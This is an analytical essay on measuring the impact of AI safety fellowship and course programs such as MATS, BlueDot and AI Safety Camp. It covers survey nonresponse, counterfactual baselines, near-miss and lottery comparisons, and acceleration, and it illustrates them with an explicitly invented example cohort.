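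According to MATS's written summary, "50–80%+" of respondents in each cohort worked at an AI safety nonprofit or company, but the lowest figure in the table is 83%. The summary may come from a different version of the data, perhaps a more accurate one.

The summary also says that alumni named professional connections and a stronger résumé as benefits more often than skills. In the table beside it, improved research or technical skill comes first with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger résumé with 30, connections with 24 and a reference from a mentor with 21. Adding the last three together partly supports the summary, but it counts anyone who named all three benefits three times.

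A placement rate from this survey won't be reliable until MATS explains the employment columns. Taken at face value, the columns would put the rate between 23% (101 of 446 people) and 99%.

MATS suggests treating the survey as evidence about the upper bound of its impact, because the bias makes the program look better. For a placement rate, this holds only if nonrespondents did no better than respondents, which is likely but still an assumption.

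### Getting more people to answer

Preventing nonresponse is better than correcting for it afterward. All graduates of ML Safety Scholars, a summer program in 2022, answered an anonymous survey and then confirmed on a separate form, under their own names, that they had done so. The program required the second form before it paid their stipends, according to *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*.

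Withholding payment until people respond works only while the program still owes them money. The retrospective acknowledges that the real test would be a later survey of what the students were doing, and by then the program would have nothing to withhold. ML4Good asks people to commit to its follow-up surveys when they apply, which costs nothing but is hard to enforce.

A program could pay alumni to answer. If the invented fellowship offered each of its 92 finishers $100 to answer a short survey, it would spend at most $9,200, about a fifth of what MATS advertises in stipend and computing for one fellow. The offer might also reduce the bias, since $100 matters more to an alumnus without a job than to one on an AI company's salary.

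An end-of-program survey that everyone answers can also show who is missing from later surveys, as long as it isn't anonymous. The National Research Council notes that when a survey follows the same people over time, researchers know a good deal about those who drop out after the first round. A program could ask all its fellows in the last week whether they have a job offer and what they plan to do next. Eighteen months later, it could check whether the fellows who ignored the follow-up had worse prospects when they left than those who answered. ML Safety Scholars couldn't have done this because its survey was anonymous. Two forms would solve the problem, an anonymous one for complaints about the program and a named one for career plans.

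### Estimating the missing outcomes

Some people will still not answer, and a program can try to estimate how they are doing. We can test methods for doing this on the invented fellowship. Of its 92 finishers, 46 responded, and 39 of those were working in AI safety, so from the survey alone, the placement rate for all finishers could be anywhere from 42% to 92%. Suppose that 18 of the 46 who did not respond were also working in the field. The true rate is then 57 out of 92, or 62%, and we can compare each method's estimate with that.

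**Weighting by application data.** A program has application forms from all its alumni, including those who never answer. Suppose that 40 of the finishers had done AI safety research before the fellowship and 52 had not. Of the first group, 28 answered and 26 of those were placed. Of the second, 18 answered and 13 of those were placed. People with research experience are overrepresented among respondents, so the fellowship calculates a placement rate for each group and weights it by the group's share of all finishers. The result is 81%, which is slightly more accurate than the original 85% but still far too high.

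Weighting failed here because placed alumni were more likely to answer even within each group. The same happened with volunteers, who responded at higher rates than non-volunteers of similar backgrounds, so the usual adjustments couldn't remove the bias. Weighting works when the data include the reason people answered. In a US survey on adult education, women were more likely to respond than men, and weighting by sex resolved the problem. Alumni's reasons for replying often arise after the program, so application forms can't record them.

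People who answer only after several reminders may resemble those who never answer, since they nearly didn't answer themselves. Suppose 30 of a fellowship's finishers replied to the first email, of whom 27 were placed, and 16 replied after reminders, of whom 12 were placed. The placement rate was 90% among early respondents and 75% among late ones. If the fellowship assumes that 75% of nonrespondents were placed too, it estimates a placement rate of 80% for all finishers.

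This needs no extra data if the survey software records dates, and a steep decline is a useful warning. But it assumes that late respondents resemble nonrespondents, which the Council says researchers are still testing. A late reply may mean only that someone was on vacation. In this example, the people who never answered were doing much worse than the late respondents, which the dates alone couldn't have shown.

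Any extrapolation to nonrespondents, including the one in ML4Good's impact assessment, assumes an outcome rate for them, whether the program bases it on late replies, weights or judgment. Readers should look for that rate first, then see how much halving it changes the result. For the invented fellowship, assuming that nonrespondents did half as well as respondents gives 64%, which is close to the truth, but the fellowship would have had no basis in its survey for choosing half.

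**Following up a random sample.** The fellowship could instead pick 15 of the 46 nonrespondents at random and keep trying to reach them, by phone, through friends or with offers of payment, until it learns what each is doing. If 6 of the 15 were working in AI safety, that would suggest a rate of 40% among all nonrespondents and 62% among all finishers, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way on the second figure. If MATS had done the same in 2024 with 25 of its roughly 85 nonrespondents, it could have narrowed its range from 54 points to about 18.

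The sample has to be random, because if staff chose whom to call, they would pick the people they expected to reach. They also have to find nearly everyone in it. If 5 of the 15 never respond, the fellowship knows nothing about a third of the sample, which adds about 17 points of uncertainty to the rate for finishers. The Council stresses that follow-ups are expensive because they need high response rates. But a fellowship has to pursue only 15 people, while a national survey might have to pursue thousands.

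The fellowship could also search public sources for all 46 alumni, since a search doesn't depend on their replying. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* combined survey data with tracking of participants, and estimated that 5 to 10% of them plausibly become AI safety researchers.

A search of public profiles misses people who don't have one, and an old profile may show a job that someone has since left. A program can estimate how often the search is wrong by running it on alumni who answered the survey, without showing the searcher their answers. If the search identified 36 of the 39 respondents who were working in AI safety, it missed about 8% of them, and finding 18 among the nonrespondents would suggest a true number of 19 or 20. This check may underestimate how many people the search misses, because people who ignore surveys may also leave fewer traces online.

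| Method | Placement rate it implies for the 46 nonrespondents | Placement rate for all 92 finishers |
|---|---|---|
| Assume they match respondents | 85% | 85% |
| Weight by application data | 78% | 81% |
| Assume they match late respondents | 75% | 80% |
| Follow up a random 15 | 40% | 62%, give or take 10 points |
| Look up all 46 | 39% | 62% |
| Count them all as not placed | 0% | 42% |

The figures are invented, so they can't prove that the methods always rank in this order. Weighting and comparing response dates would have worked well enough if nonrespondents had been doing about as well as late respondents. But both methods use outcomes only from people who answered, so they can't detect a difference that appears only among people who didn't. The other two methods collect new information about nonrespondents. For a cohort of this size, the best plan is probably to look up everybody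 and then follow up intensively on a random sample of those whose outcomes are still unclear.

### The corrected placement rate

The invented fellowship looked up all 46 nonrespondents and found 18 working in AI safety and 28 doing something else. Adding the person who left early for an AI safety job completes the list of everyone admitted. Few real searches would find every nonrespondent. If 8 of those 28 had been untraceable, the fellowship should have reported a range for how many worked in AI safety.

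| | Works in AI safety | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished and answered | 39 | 7 | 46 |
| Finished and did not answer | 18 | 28 | 46 |
| Left early | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Everyone admitted | 58 | 42 | 100 |

Among people who finished the fellowship, 68% of those who worked in AI safety answered the survey, compared with 20% of those who did not work in the field. The fellowship's application page listed a placement rate of 85%, but the rate for everyone it admitted is 58%. Nonresponse accounts for 23 points of the difference, and leaving out the people who quit early accounts for the other 4.

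## Estimating how many would have entered anyway

Of the 100 people the invented fellowship admitted, 58 work in AI safety. To estimate how many of them would be working there anyway, the fellowship needs a stand-in for what would have happened without the program. The easiest one to get is what its fellows were doing before they started, and the best is a control group chosen by lottery.

### Before and after

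The organizers of the 2022 alignment course in Cambridge made the easiest comparison, between participants before and after the course. Of the 342 people they accepted, 18, or 5%, were already working on AI safety at the start. In early 2024, by which time BlueDot was running the course, they surveyed alumni, searched for each person online and found 123 working on AI safety roughly full-time, 105 more than two years earlier. BlueDot gives the share as 37%, although 123 out of 342 is 36%.

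The organizers counted carefully, keeping everyone they had accepted in the denominator and not relying on survey responses. But using 5% as the baseline rate assumes that, without the course, none of the other 324 people would have entered the field within two years. That is hard to believe, because 85 of the 105 had written on their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for getting there. People tend to apply for a course like this once they have started moving towards the field, and many would have continued without it.

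If each of the 324 had a 1.6% chance per month of finding AI safety work on their own, about 104 would have found it within 24 months, which would account for the whole rise without any effect from the course. The field was also growing, so anyone interested in 2022 had more places to work by 2024.

Selection makes the error larger, because more committed people would find work faster on their own. A before-and-after comparison therefore sets the baseline too low, and it most overstates the effects of programs that admit the most committed applicants.

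### What participants believe

Many programs ask alumni what would have happened without the program, because alumni know things about their own alternatives that application forms don't record. In the 2024 MATS survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS.

MATS reported the "probably" and "possibly" answers as one number, although they mean very different things. Suppose "probably" means a 75% chance that the paper would not exist and "possibly" means a 25% chance. If 68% of respondents said "probably" and 10% said "possibly", MATS was responsible for about 54% of the publications. If 10% said "probably" and 68% said "possibly", the figure is about 25%. MATS could settle this by publishing the two percentages separately.

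Even a confident answer would reveal little about the baseline rate. MATS gives each fellow a mentor and usually a project, so a particular paper might well not exist without the program. But the same fellow might have written a different paper elsewhere and ended up in the same job.

People may also be unable to judge such things. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021), in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, checked participants' opinions against three experiments that had randomly assigned people to job or welfare programs. Because the experiments had control groups, they could estimate how much different kinds of participants had gained and see whether those who gained more also gave the program more credit. In two experiments, they found essentially no relationship. In the third, a Connecticut welfare program called Jobs First, they found a modest one, mainly among older participants, and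 they suspect that better wording of the question explains it.

One of the two failures was the JTPA experiment. *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2020) examined which factors did predict trainees' opinions of the program. Trainees thought better of it if they had received more intensive services, if they were doing well afterward, and if they were doing better than before. They were apparently estimating the program's effect by comparing their situations before and after it. A fellow who had no AI safety job two years ago and has one now may reason in the same way, so her opinion can repeat the error of treating BlueDot's rise from 5% to 36% as the program's effect. A program can therefore collect grateful testimonials by admitting people who were about to succeed anyway.

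Asking for numbers makes answers less vague but not necessarily less biased. McKenzie (2018), in *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, surveyed people who had entered a business plan competition that was run as an experiment, with winners receiving $50,000 on average. He asked winners for the percent chance that they would be running a firm if they had lost, and losers for the chance if they had won. Losers were reasonably accurate about their chance of running a firm, but they greatly overestimated how much winning would have helped a firm grow. Winners overestimated how much the prize had helped their firms survive and grow. The answers also couldn't show which groups of people had benefited most.

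Fellows are more like the winners, so their answers probably put the baseline too low. Nobody has tested this in AI safety, where the routes into the field are few and people may know them well. One alumnus of AI Safety Camp, now at Apollo Research, wrote in the discussion of *Funding case AI Safety Camp 10* that the camp's counterfactual impact on him was probably high, since no other formal program could have replaced it. That is a better reason than general gratitude, but it compares the camp only with other programs and leaves out people who enter the field without one. The same page lists six of the camp's alumni at Apollo, including both co-founders, one of whom has said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. MATS cautions that its alumni's accounts of its contribution are subjective, not controlled estimates.

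A program can make these opinions more useful by collecting them earlier and from every applicant. It could ask applicants for the percent chance that they will be working in AI safety in 18 months if they don't get a place, and later check how many of the rejected applicants are. If rejected applicants gave themselves a 60% chance on average and 40% of them are working in the field, the program has learned that its applicants are too optimistic, and can discount the forecasts of those it admitted.

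### Judging case by case

BlueDot did not claim credit for all 105 new entrants. It reviewed their applications and found that 20 had planned a different career or had no career plan. It then compared those plans with what the 20 had done since, read their survey answers, and judged that most of them would not be working in AI safety without the course.

If none of the 20 would have entered without the course, the program effect is 6 percentage points and the baseline rate is 30%. At £440 per student, the course cost about £150,000 in total. That is about £1,400 for each of the 105 people in the before-and-after rise, but £7,500 for each of the 20.

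BlueDot's judgment is much more believable than the raw rise, but BlueDot assumes that everyone who had wanted an AI safety career would have entered anyway. Plenty of people with tentative plans never carry them out. If the course made the difference for a quarter of the 85 who had wanted such a career, it added another 21 people, which roughly doubles its effect. On the other hand, the 20 who had not planned on one had all applied for a course on AI alignment, so they must have been more interested in the field than their plans suggest. Because BlueDot looked only at alumni who are now in the field, it could not find anyone whom the course had put off.

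Arb Research made a similar judgment about AI Safety Camp, a mostly online program in which small teams work on a research project alongside a job or degree. Arb estimated that 5 to 10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers, and meant this to describe people the camp added to the field. The camp had 251 participants in its first eight editions, so the estimate implies 13 to 25 new researchers. The organizers summarized an early version of the estimate as one new researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000.

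Arb looked for people whose involvement in AI safety rose sharply after the camp, and it acknowledged the weakness of this approach. The camp draws people who are already interested in AI safety, so those whose involvement rose may not have needed it to break into research. Involvement would rise sharply if the camp launched someone's career, but also if they had already decided to change careers and joined the camp as a first step.

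The evaluation also had a possible conflict of interest, which Remmelt, one of the camp's organizers, described in the discussion under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. The head of Arb's side had stepped back and appointed a main evaluator with no connection to the camp, but someone else at Arb had taken part in early editions. Remmelt thought this was reason enough to take the report "with a grain of salt". The connection may have mattered less than the method, since a friendly evaluator could easily have produced a figure higher than 5 to 10%. Another organizer had asked Arb to interview the camp's most successful alumni about how much it had helped them, but admitted being unsure how far they would have succeeded without it. Such interviews have all the problems of relying on participants' opinions, and they leave out unsuccessful participants.

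Case-by-case judgments can therefore err in either direction. An evaluator who attributes a sudden change to the program will set the baseline too low, and one who treats every earlier sign of interest as proof that the person would have entered anyway will set it too high. The judgments by BlueDot and Arb are similar, at about 6% and 5 to 10% of participants, but both depend on guesses about individual lives that nobody can check.

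### Near-miss applicants

Programs can check guesses about how many participants would have entered the field anyway against what rejected applicants went on to do. The useful ones are near-miss applicants, who scored just below the last person admitted. A program with 100 places might compare its fellows with the next 100 people on its list, or compare only the last few it admitted with the first few it turned down.

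The comparison works because scores are noisy. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers on a ten-point scale. The average rating barely moved, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. If such changes are independent, two people who start 3 points apart will swap places about 6% of the time, and two who start 0.3 points apart will swap about 44% of the time. So a program's ranking may be a good guide to who is in the top or bottom half, but close to random for people just above or below the cutoff. If mostly luck decided which of those people got in, later differences between them should come from the program.

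Researchers call the formal version a regression discontinuity design. They plot each applicant's outcome against her score and look for a jump at the cutoff:

effect at the cutoff = expected outcome just above it − expected outcome just below it

Outcomes may well rise with scores across the whole range, because stronger applicants do better. But that rise should be gradual, so a sudden jump at the admission cutoff is hard to explain by ability.

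### A precedent from Dutch research grants

Thomas-Walters says *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied much the same situation. The Netherlands gives grants of €250,000 to promising researchers who have recently finished a PhD. Committees score the applications, and everyone above a threshold gets a grant. Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers, and followed both groups for years.

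| Outcome | Just below the threshold | Just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a midcareer grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a midcareer grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

If the first grant were a fellowship and the midcareer grant were a job, the narrow winners' placement rate would be 26%, the baseline would be about 10%, and the program effect would be about 16 points. Over eight years, narrow winners also received more than twice as much in later grants as narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000.

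Bol and colleagues made two checks that an AI safety program could copy. They compared the groups' publications and citations from before the competition and found no jump at the threshold, so the narrow winners had not started out as noticeably better researchers. They also compared neighboring ranks elsewhere on the list, such as people just above the threshold with those a little further up. A small difference in rank came with a large difference in winning later grants only at the threshold.

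The winners' publications and citations did not jump after the grant either. Part of the effect came from the losers, who were less likely to apply for a midcareer grant. Among those who did apply, about 44% of narrow winners and 25% of narrow losers succeeded. The difference in application rates accounts for 5 to 8 points of the 16-point gap, depending on how one divides it.

This matters for fellowships because rejected applicants have been through a rejection as well as missing the program. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* warns that rejection letters can discourage people so much that they leave AI safety entirely, and criticizes many organizations for sending everyone the same letter, however close they came. If some near-misses give up for this reason, their placement rate is lower than it would have been without the program, which makes the program look better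 than it is. Bol and colleagues suggest telling people how close they were, which would cost nothing and might also make the near-misses a better comparison group.

A larger replication found a much smaller effect. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a reviewed preprint, covers 14 programs run by six funders in Europe and North America. Across all applicants, 26% of those who won early funding later won more, compared with 15% of those who did not. Near the cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%, a difference of about 3 points before rounding. So about three-quarters of the overall 11-point gap seems to have come from selection. The 3-point estimate is itself uncertain, because the sample near the cutoff was fairly small and most of the funders had no strict threshold, so the researchers had to estimate the cutoff.

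Comparing all winners with all losers would have overstated the effect almost fourfold. Applying one program's effect to another is also risky, since both studies used near-misses and one found an effect about five times as large as the other.

### What near-misses can't show

A near-miss comparison measures a program's effect on people close to the cutoff. Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants for programs such as ML4Good objected that a program mostly exists for its best participants. In a cohort of 15, he expects the top three to achieve more than the other 12 combined. Nobody comparable to those three is turned down, so the comparison can't estimate the program's effect on them. Thomas-Walters agreed that the result applies only near the cutoff. She thinks it is the right number for a funder deciding whether a program should take 70 people instead of 60, but not necessarily for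 one deciding whether the program should exist.

The same commenter pointed out that some programs don't fill a fixed number of places. ML4Good might run a course for 15 because 15 of 100 applicants pass its bar, but it would have taken 25 if 25 had passed. He still expected the 15th and 16th applicants to be similar, so comparing them would work there too. But the program would need to record scores for applicants below the bar, not only that they were rejected.

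Some near-misses will apply again and get in, and others will attend a different fellowship. Of the roughly 2,200 applicants to MATS in summer 2026, 569 had applied before. Both routes raise the near-misses' placement rate and shrink the gap between them and the people admitted. Removing these people from the comparison would make the program look better than it is, because they are likely to be the keenest of the near-misses. It is safer to keep everyone in the group the first decision put them in and to report how many near-misses later got a place in this or another program.

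Some near-misses enter the field through another program, and how much this matters depends on the question. A funder deciding whether to support one fellowship while the others continue can fairly count these people in the baseline, because fellows would have had the same option. But the gap between fellows and near-misses understates what fellowships as a whole add to the field. If a quarter of near-misses go on to an equally good program, the gap captures only three-quarters of the effect of having a fellowship at all.

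The 63 people MATS waitlisted in summer 2026 are a suitable comparison group. Mentors had ranked all of them, so they may have missed out mainly because places were limited. Because each research group made its own ranking, there is no single cutoff, and the best comparison would match the last person admitted to a group with the first person on its waitlist. It is too early to know this cohort's outcomes at 18 months, but MATS has several earlier rounds of applications. BlueDot could make a similar comparison with the applicants it rejected. Its organizers looked up all 342 people they had accepted in 2022, and looking up the 108 they rejected would have added about a third to the work.

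### Drawing lots

Randomizing admission removes the need to argue that people on either side of a cutoff are similar. A program would hold a lottery among applicants near the cutoff, leaving out those it is sure about, and track both the winners and the losers. In the discussion of Thomas-Walters's audit, a commenter who compared MATS with global health programs suggested doing this for a single application round.

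Kidd had several objections. He expects AGI (artificial intelligence that matches humans across most tasks) within a few years, so every cohort matters, and a slightly worse set of fellows could waste the time of the most valuable mentors. He regards mentors as MATS's main clients, and MATS cannot make them take someone they don't want. The results that matter most to him, such as new organizations, leading roles and important research, usually appear 6 to 18 months after the program. He also wondered what anyone would do with the answer.

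The commenter replied to the last point that an experiment shows how a program helps as well as how much. MATS might learn that it gets people more jobs but not better ones, or that some fellows end up building more capable AI instead of making it safer. As for quality, swapping the last fellow for the first person on the waitlist makes almost no difference if mentors can't tell close applicants apart. If they can, the lottery does lower quality, but near-misses are then also weaker than the people just above them, so a comparison without a lottery will be biased. A program would therefore learn more from an experiment if it trusts its own ranking near the cutoff.

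The objection about mentors rules out assigning fellows at random, but not every lottery. A mentor with one place left could name two people she would be happy to supervise and let MATS draw between them. This would also answer most of the worry about fairness. Other commenters were concerned that the best applicant overall might lose the draw, and suggested announcing the lottery in advance and giving the losers a certificate showing they had been selected.

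Kidd's argument about time is stronger. Suppose 30 mentors each choose between two people by lottery. With 30 winners and 30 losers, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 25 percentage points. To have a good chance of detecting an effect of 18 points, MATS would need about 120 people in each group, or four such rounds. With an 18-month follow-up, results would take more than two years, which is a long wait for someone who expects AGI in a few years.

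Thomas-Walters replied that this urgency is a reason to use the near-misses MATS already has. That would not require randomizing anyone or making any cohort worse, and for older rounds the 18 months have already passed, so none of Kidd's three objections applies. The commenter who had proposed the experiment supported the idea but trusted it less than the experiment, because a program could run the analysis privately and publish only a flattering result. Another commenter suggested preventing this by publishing the analysis plan and definitions in advance and having someone who doesn't know who was admitted code the outcomes. Because applicants gave their details for an admissions decision, not for research, Thomas-Walters recommends asking past applicants for consent or documenting a legal basis for going ahead without it.

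### The invented cohort's near-misses

Following this advice, the invented fellowship looks up the 100 applicants who scored just below its cutoff, using the same census date, definition and search as for its fellows. It finds 40 of them working in AI safety, compared with 58 of the 100 people it admitted. If the fellows would have entered the field at the same rate as the near-misses without the program, the baseline rate is 40% and the program effect is 18 percentage points.

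With groups of this size, chance alone could move the gap a good deal. The usual formula for its standard error is

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 100 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 100) ≈ 0.07

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 14 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 4 to 32 points. The fellowship probably had some effect, but the interval is too wide to show whether it added 5 people to the field or 30. Pooling three cohorts with the same results would narrow the interval to between 10 and 26 points, which is why Thomas-Walters wants programs to combine their data.

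However, more data wouldn't correct for differences between the groups. The table shows how far some plausible differences would each shift the 18-point estimate on their own.

| If, for example | The effect is really |
|---|---|
| Applicants' chances without the fellowship fall by 0.1 points with each place in the ranking | 8 points |
| 5 near-misses would be in the field if rejection had not put them off | 13 points |
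| The search missed 4 near-misses who work in AI safety | 14 points |
| 4 near-misses are in the field only because they reapplied and got in a year later | 22 points |

The slope in the ranking is the most serious problem here because the comparison covers so many people. The median fellow ranks 100 places above the median near-miss, so even a difference of 0.1 points per place adds up to 10 points. Comparing only the last 30 people admitted with the first 30 rejected would reduce that error to 3 points but widen the margin of error from 14 points to 25. With pooled data, the fellowship could compare only people near the cutoff and still have enough of them for a useful estimate. Until then, it should report the gap for both the wide and the narrow group, and check whether the fellows and near-misses had similar experience and credentials when they applied.

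Staff know their fellows and will find most of them, but they may have only a name and an old email address for a near-miss. If the fellowship could not trace 10 of the 60 near-misses it counted as outside the field, the near-misses' placement rate could be from 40% to 50%, depending on how many of those 10 work in the field. The gap between fellows and near-misses could then be from 8 to 18 points.

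Near-misses also compete with fellows for the same jobs. When an employer hires a fellow instead of a near-miss, the fellows' placement rate rises by a percentage point and the near-misses' rate falls by a percentage point. The gap grows by 2 percentage points even though the field is no larger.

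## What a program adds for people who would have entered anyway, and whom to admit

The estimate of 18 extra people leaves out the invented fellowship's other 40 fellows who work in AI safety, because they would have done so without it. But the fellowship may have helped some of them to start sooner, do better research or found an organization. For a program that picks the strongest applicants, such benefits could be most of what it achieves. Kidd takes this view of MATS. He told Thomas-Walters that its main goal is to "accelerate talent into AI safety careers as fast as possible", and he doesn't claim that every alumnus needed MATS to get hired.

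### Acceleration

Acceleration means entering the field earlier than one would have otherwise. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a post by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, includes testimonials that describe it. Julian Hazell thinks he would probably have found his way into AI governance eventually, but a career grant and a fellowship made him useful much sooner. His colleague Catherine Brewer guesses that having friends at Oxford who thought about AI safety sped her up by about six months. The grantmaker admits cherry-picking the testimonials to some extent, so they show that acceleration happens but not how common it is.

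In the 2024 MATS survey, 10% of respondents (about 7 people) said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than 6 months, and 14% (about 10 people) said by 1 to 6 months. If the first group gained 9 months on average and the second gained 3.5, the average over all respondents is 1.4 months. These answers have the usual problems of self-report and nonresponse. They also concern papers, not jobs, and a paper can appear half a year early without changing when its author starts work.

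If the fellowship did much better than that, and all 40 people who would have entered anyway started 6 months early, it would add 20 researcher-years. An extra entrant adds every year she works in the field, so the comparison depends on how many years matter.

| Years of work that count | Extra entrants who would add the same 20 years |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 |

Someone who expects AGI within a few years, as Kidd does, should therefore care much more about acceleration than someone thinking about whole careers. Even so, the fellowship's 18 extra entrants would add 36 researcher-years over two years, compared with 20 from acceleration. If each of the 40 gained only 1.4 months, acceleration would add less than 5 researcher-years.

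A fellowship can also slow people down. Someone who could have started a job in June but spends 12 weeks in a program and then takes a long extension loses time, unless her research during the fellowship is as useful as the job would have been.

A single follow-up can't show whether a program brought more people into the field or only brought them in earlier. Suppose the invented fellowship tracks its 100 fellows and 100 near-misses for three years.

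| Months after admission | Fellows in the field | Near-misses in the field | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 12 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 18 | 58 | 40 | 18 |
| 24 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 36 | 62 | 60 | 2 |

An evaluator who looked only at 12 months would credit the program with 25 people, while one who looked only at 36 months would credit it with 2. Adding up the gap over the whole period, with straight lines between the points and a start at zero, gives about 40 researcher-years, nearly all from acceleration. A program could do the same calculation with real start dates. Thomas-Walters made this point to Kidd, noting that time to a first job is easy to observe for both groups. So a program that aims to accelerate people needs a comparison group just as much as one that aims to recruit new people.

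### Better work and new organizations

A program can also improve the work that people do once they are in the field. A fuller measure of what it adds for each person is

value added = (chance of entering with it × value of the work with it) − (chance without it × value of the work without it)

If the 40 fellows who would have entered anyway each do 10% better work because of the fellowship, that is worth as much each year as 4 extra entrants.

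A good mentor plausibly has this effect. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that research taste was perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to find. It used the term to mean the ability to spot promising questions, choose projects of the right size and set priorities without constant guidance. People may well learn this skill best by working beside someone who has it.

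Nobody has shown that these programs improve fellows' research. Kidd suggested that a panel of experts could assess fellows' research at the end of the program, but if the fellows were already strong, their research would look good whether or not they had learned anything. The panel would also need to judge later work by applicants who narrowly missed admission, without knowing who had attended. The Dutch grant winners did not publish more or get more citations than the people who narrowly missed out, which is a reason not to assume that a program improves fellows' work.

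New organizations are the clearest reason not to judge programs only by how many people they bring into the field. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Marius Hobbhahn first read about the dangers of advanced AI in 2015, did a machine learning PhD to prepare for AI safety work, and was already doing safety research on a grant in 2022, before he joined MATS in early 2023. He had arguably entered the field by then, so MATS would get no credit for him in a count of extra entrants. Yet he traces Apollo Research to MATS, because he had time there to develop an agenda and found his first colleagues.

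Hobbhahn also credits the personal grants, the people who encouraged him, and the donors who provided Apollo's starting capital. If each of these was necessary, each funder could claim full credit for Apollo, much as a course and a fellowship can both claim credit for the same graduate.

People also disagree about how much a new organization is worth. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that grantmakers have overemphasized individual contributors and have sometimes deliberately held back the growth of young organizations. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders. Żurek guesses that people start a few dozen organizations a year at most and that perhaps only a few of them achieve much.

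A program that makes claims about founding should count the organizations its fellows and near-misses have started, including those that closed, and ask what the founders and early staff would otherwise have done. Founding is rare, so the comparison would need a lot of people. If 10 of 100 fellows and 4 of 100 near-misses had founded something, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, which is larger than the 6-point gap.

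### Cheaper screening for employers

Some of the benefit may go to employers. The people MATS interviewed said that senior researchers who can supervise others are scarce, so organizations can't take on juniors who need a lot of help. To choose whom to hire, they rely mainly on having worked with a candidate or on a reference from someone whose judgment they know. A fellowship provides both over several months. Anthropic says that more than 40% of the first cohort in its fellows program later joined the company full-time.

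Selecting good people is useful to employers even when those people would have entered the field anyway, though it makes the program's effect harder to evaluate. A program that taught its participants nothing could still correctly identify the best 20 people in a cohort of 100. Employers could then hire those 20 instead of spending months looking for them. The program might not add anyone to the field, but it would save senior people's time and probably prevent some bad hires.

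When a commenter raised this point, Thomas-Walters agreed and suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. Another test is whether something cheaper would screen candidates as well. Some organizations told MATS that they would like four-week work trials purely for hiring, which could screen four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research. Four weeks of the current MATS stipend costs $6,400, compared with $43,200 for a full fellowship's stipend and computing. If employers learned as much from a trial, they would have no reason to value a fellowship's screening above the trial's price. However, organizations also complained that even a three-month project is often too short to tell whether someone can work independently.

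Screening can hurt people who don't get in. If employers start to treat a fellowship as a credential, equally good applicants who were narrowly rejected may get fewer interviews. The gap in job outcomes between them and the fellows then widens although nobody has learned anything, and a study that measured only those outcomes would attribute the whole gap to the program.

### When a few people produce most of the value

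The discussion so far has counted all researchers equally, although their impact differs. A commenter on Thomas-Walters's audit imagined a cohort of 60 in which one person accounts for about half the impact. If that is realistic, a program might be right to pursue that one person, even if it adds fewer people to the field as a result.

That could hold even if such people are the likeliest to enter without help, as Thomas-Walters replied, because a program's benefit depends on the size of the gain multiplied by the value of the person. In the log-odds model, the people who gain most have a 38% chance of entering on their own, and a program raises it by about 24 points. The table shows how valuable someone with a higher starting chance must be for a program to do equally well by admitting her.

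| Chance without the program | Gain from the program | Value needed, relative to someone who starts at 38% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 points | 2 times |
| 90% | 6 points | 4 times |
| 95% | 3 points | 8 times |
| 99% | 0.6 points | about 40 times |

A program should admit an applicant if it can recognize that she is worth as much as the 59 others in her cohort combined, because she clears the threshold in every row of the table. Admitting a whole cohort of merely good applicants would be harder to justify on the same grounds.

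It is difficult to recognize in advance who will excel. In the retrospective ratings of 60 junior researchers that Thomas-Walters cites, the two who turned out strongest had at first been "somewhat above average" and "below average". The ML4Good commenter is more confident, and doesn't think anyone from the bottom tenth of those admitted has ever surprised the program by performing in the top tenth. Raters may be able to spot people who won't excel without being able to tell which of the others will.

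In that case, even if people differ enormously in value, top-rated applicants are worth only modestly more on average than other applicants. Suppose one person in 60 is worth 59 ordinary researchers, and such people make up 5% of the top-rated tenth of applicants and 1.3% of the rest. The average top-rated applicant is then worth 3.9 ordinary researchers and the average other applicant about 1.8, a ratio of 2.2. According to the table, that ratio justifies picking the top-rated applicants if they would have an 80% chance of entering the field without the program, but not if they would have a 90% chance.

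A defender of MATS could answer that a program does more for exceptional people than get them into the field. If it makes the best researcher in the cohort 5% more productive, that adds as much as 3 ordinary researchers would. This argument is sound, but it requires evidence that programs improve the work of their best participants. A near-miss comparison can't provide that evidence.

### What college waitlists show

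Earlier studies of selective colleges mostly found little effect on average earnings. Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2023), in *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*, also looked at top outcomes. They compared applicants who got in from the waitlists at "Ivy-Plus" colleges (the Ivy League, Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford) with waitlisted applicants who didn't.

To find out whether the colleges had taken the better applicants off the waitlist, the researchers checked whether students admitted by one college were also more likely to get into the others. They weren't, which suggests that the final choice depended on accidents, such as which instrument the college orchestra was missing. MATS could run the same check on its own waitlist by recording how applicants fared at other fellowships.

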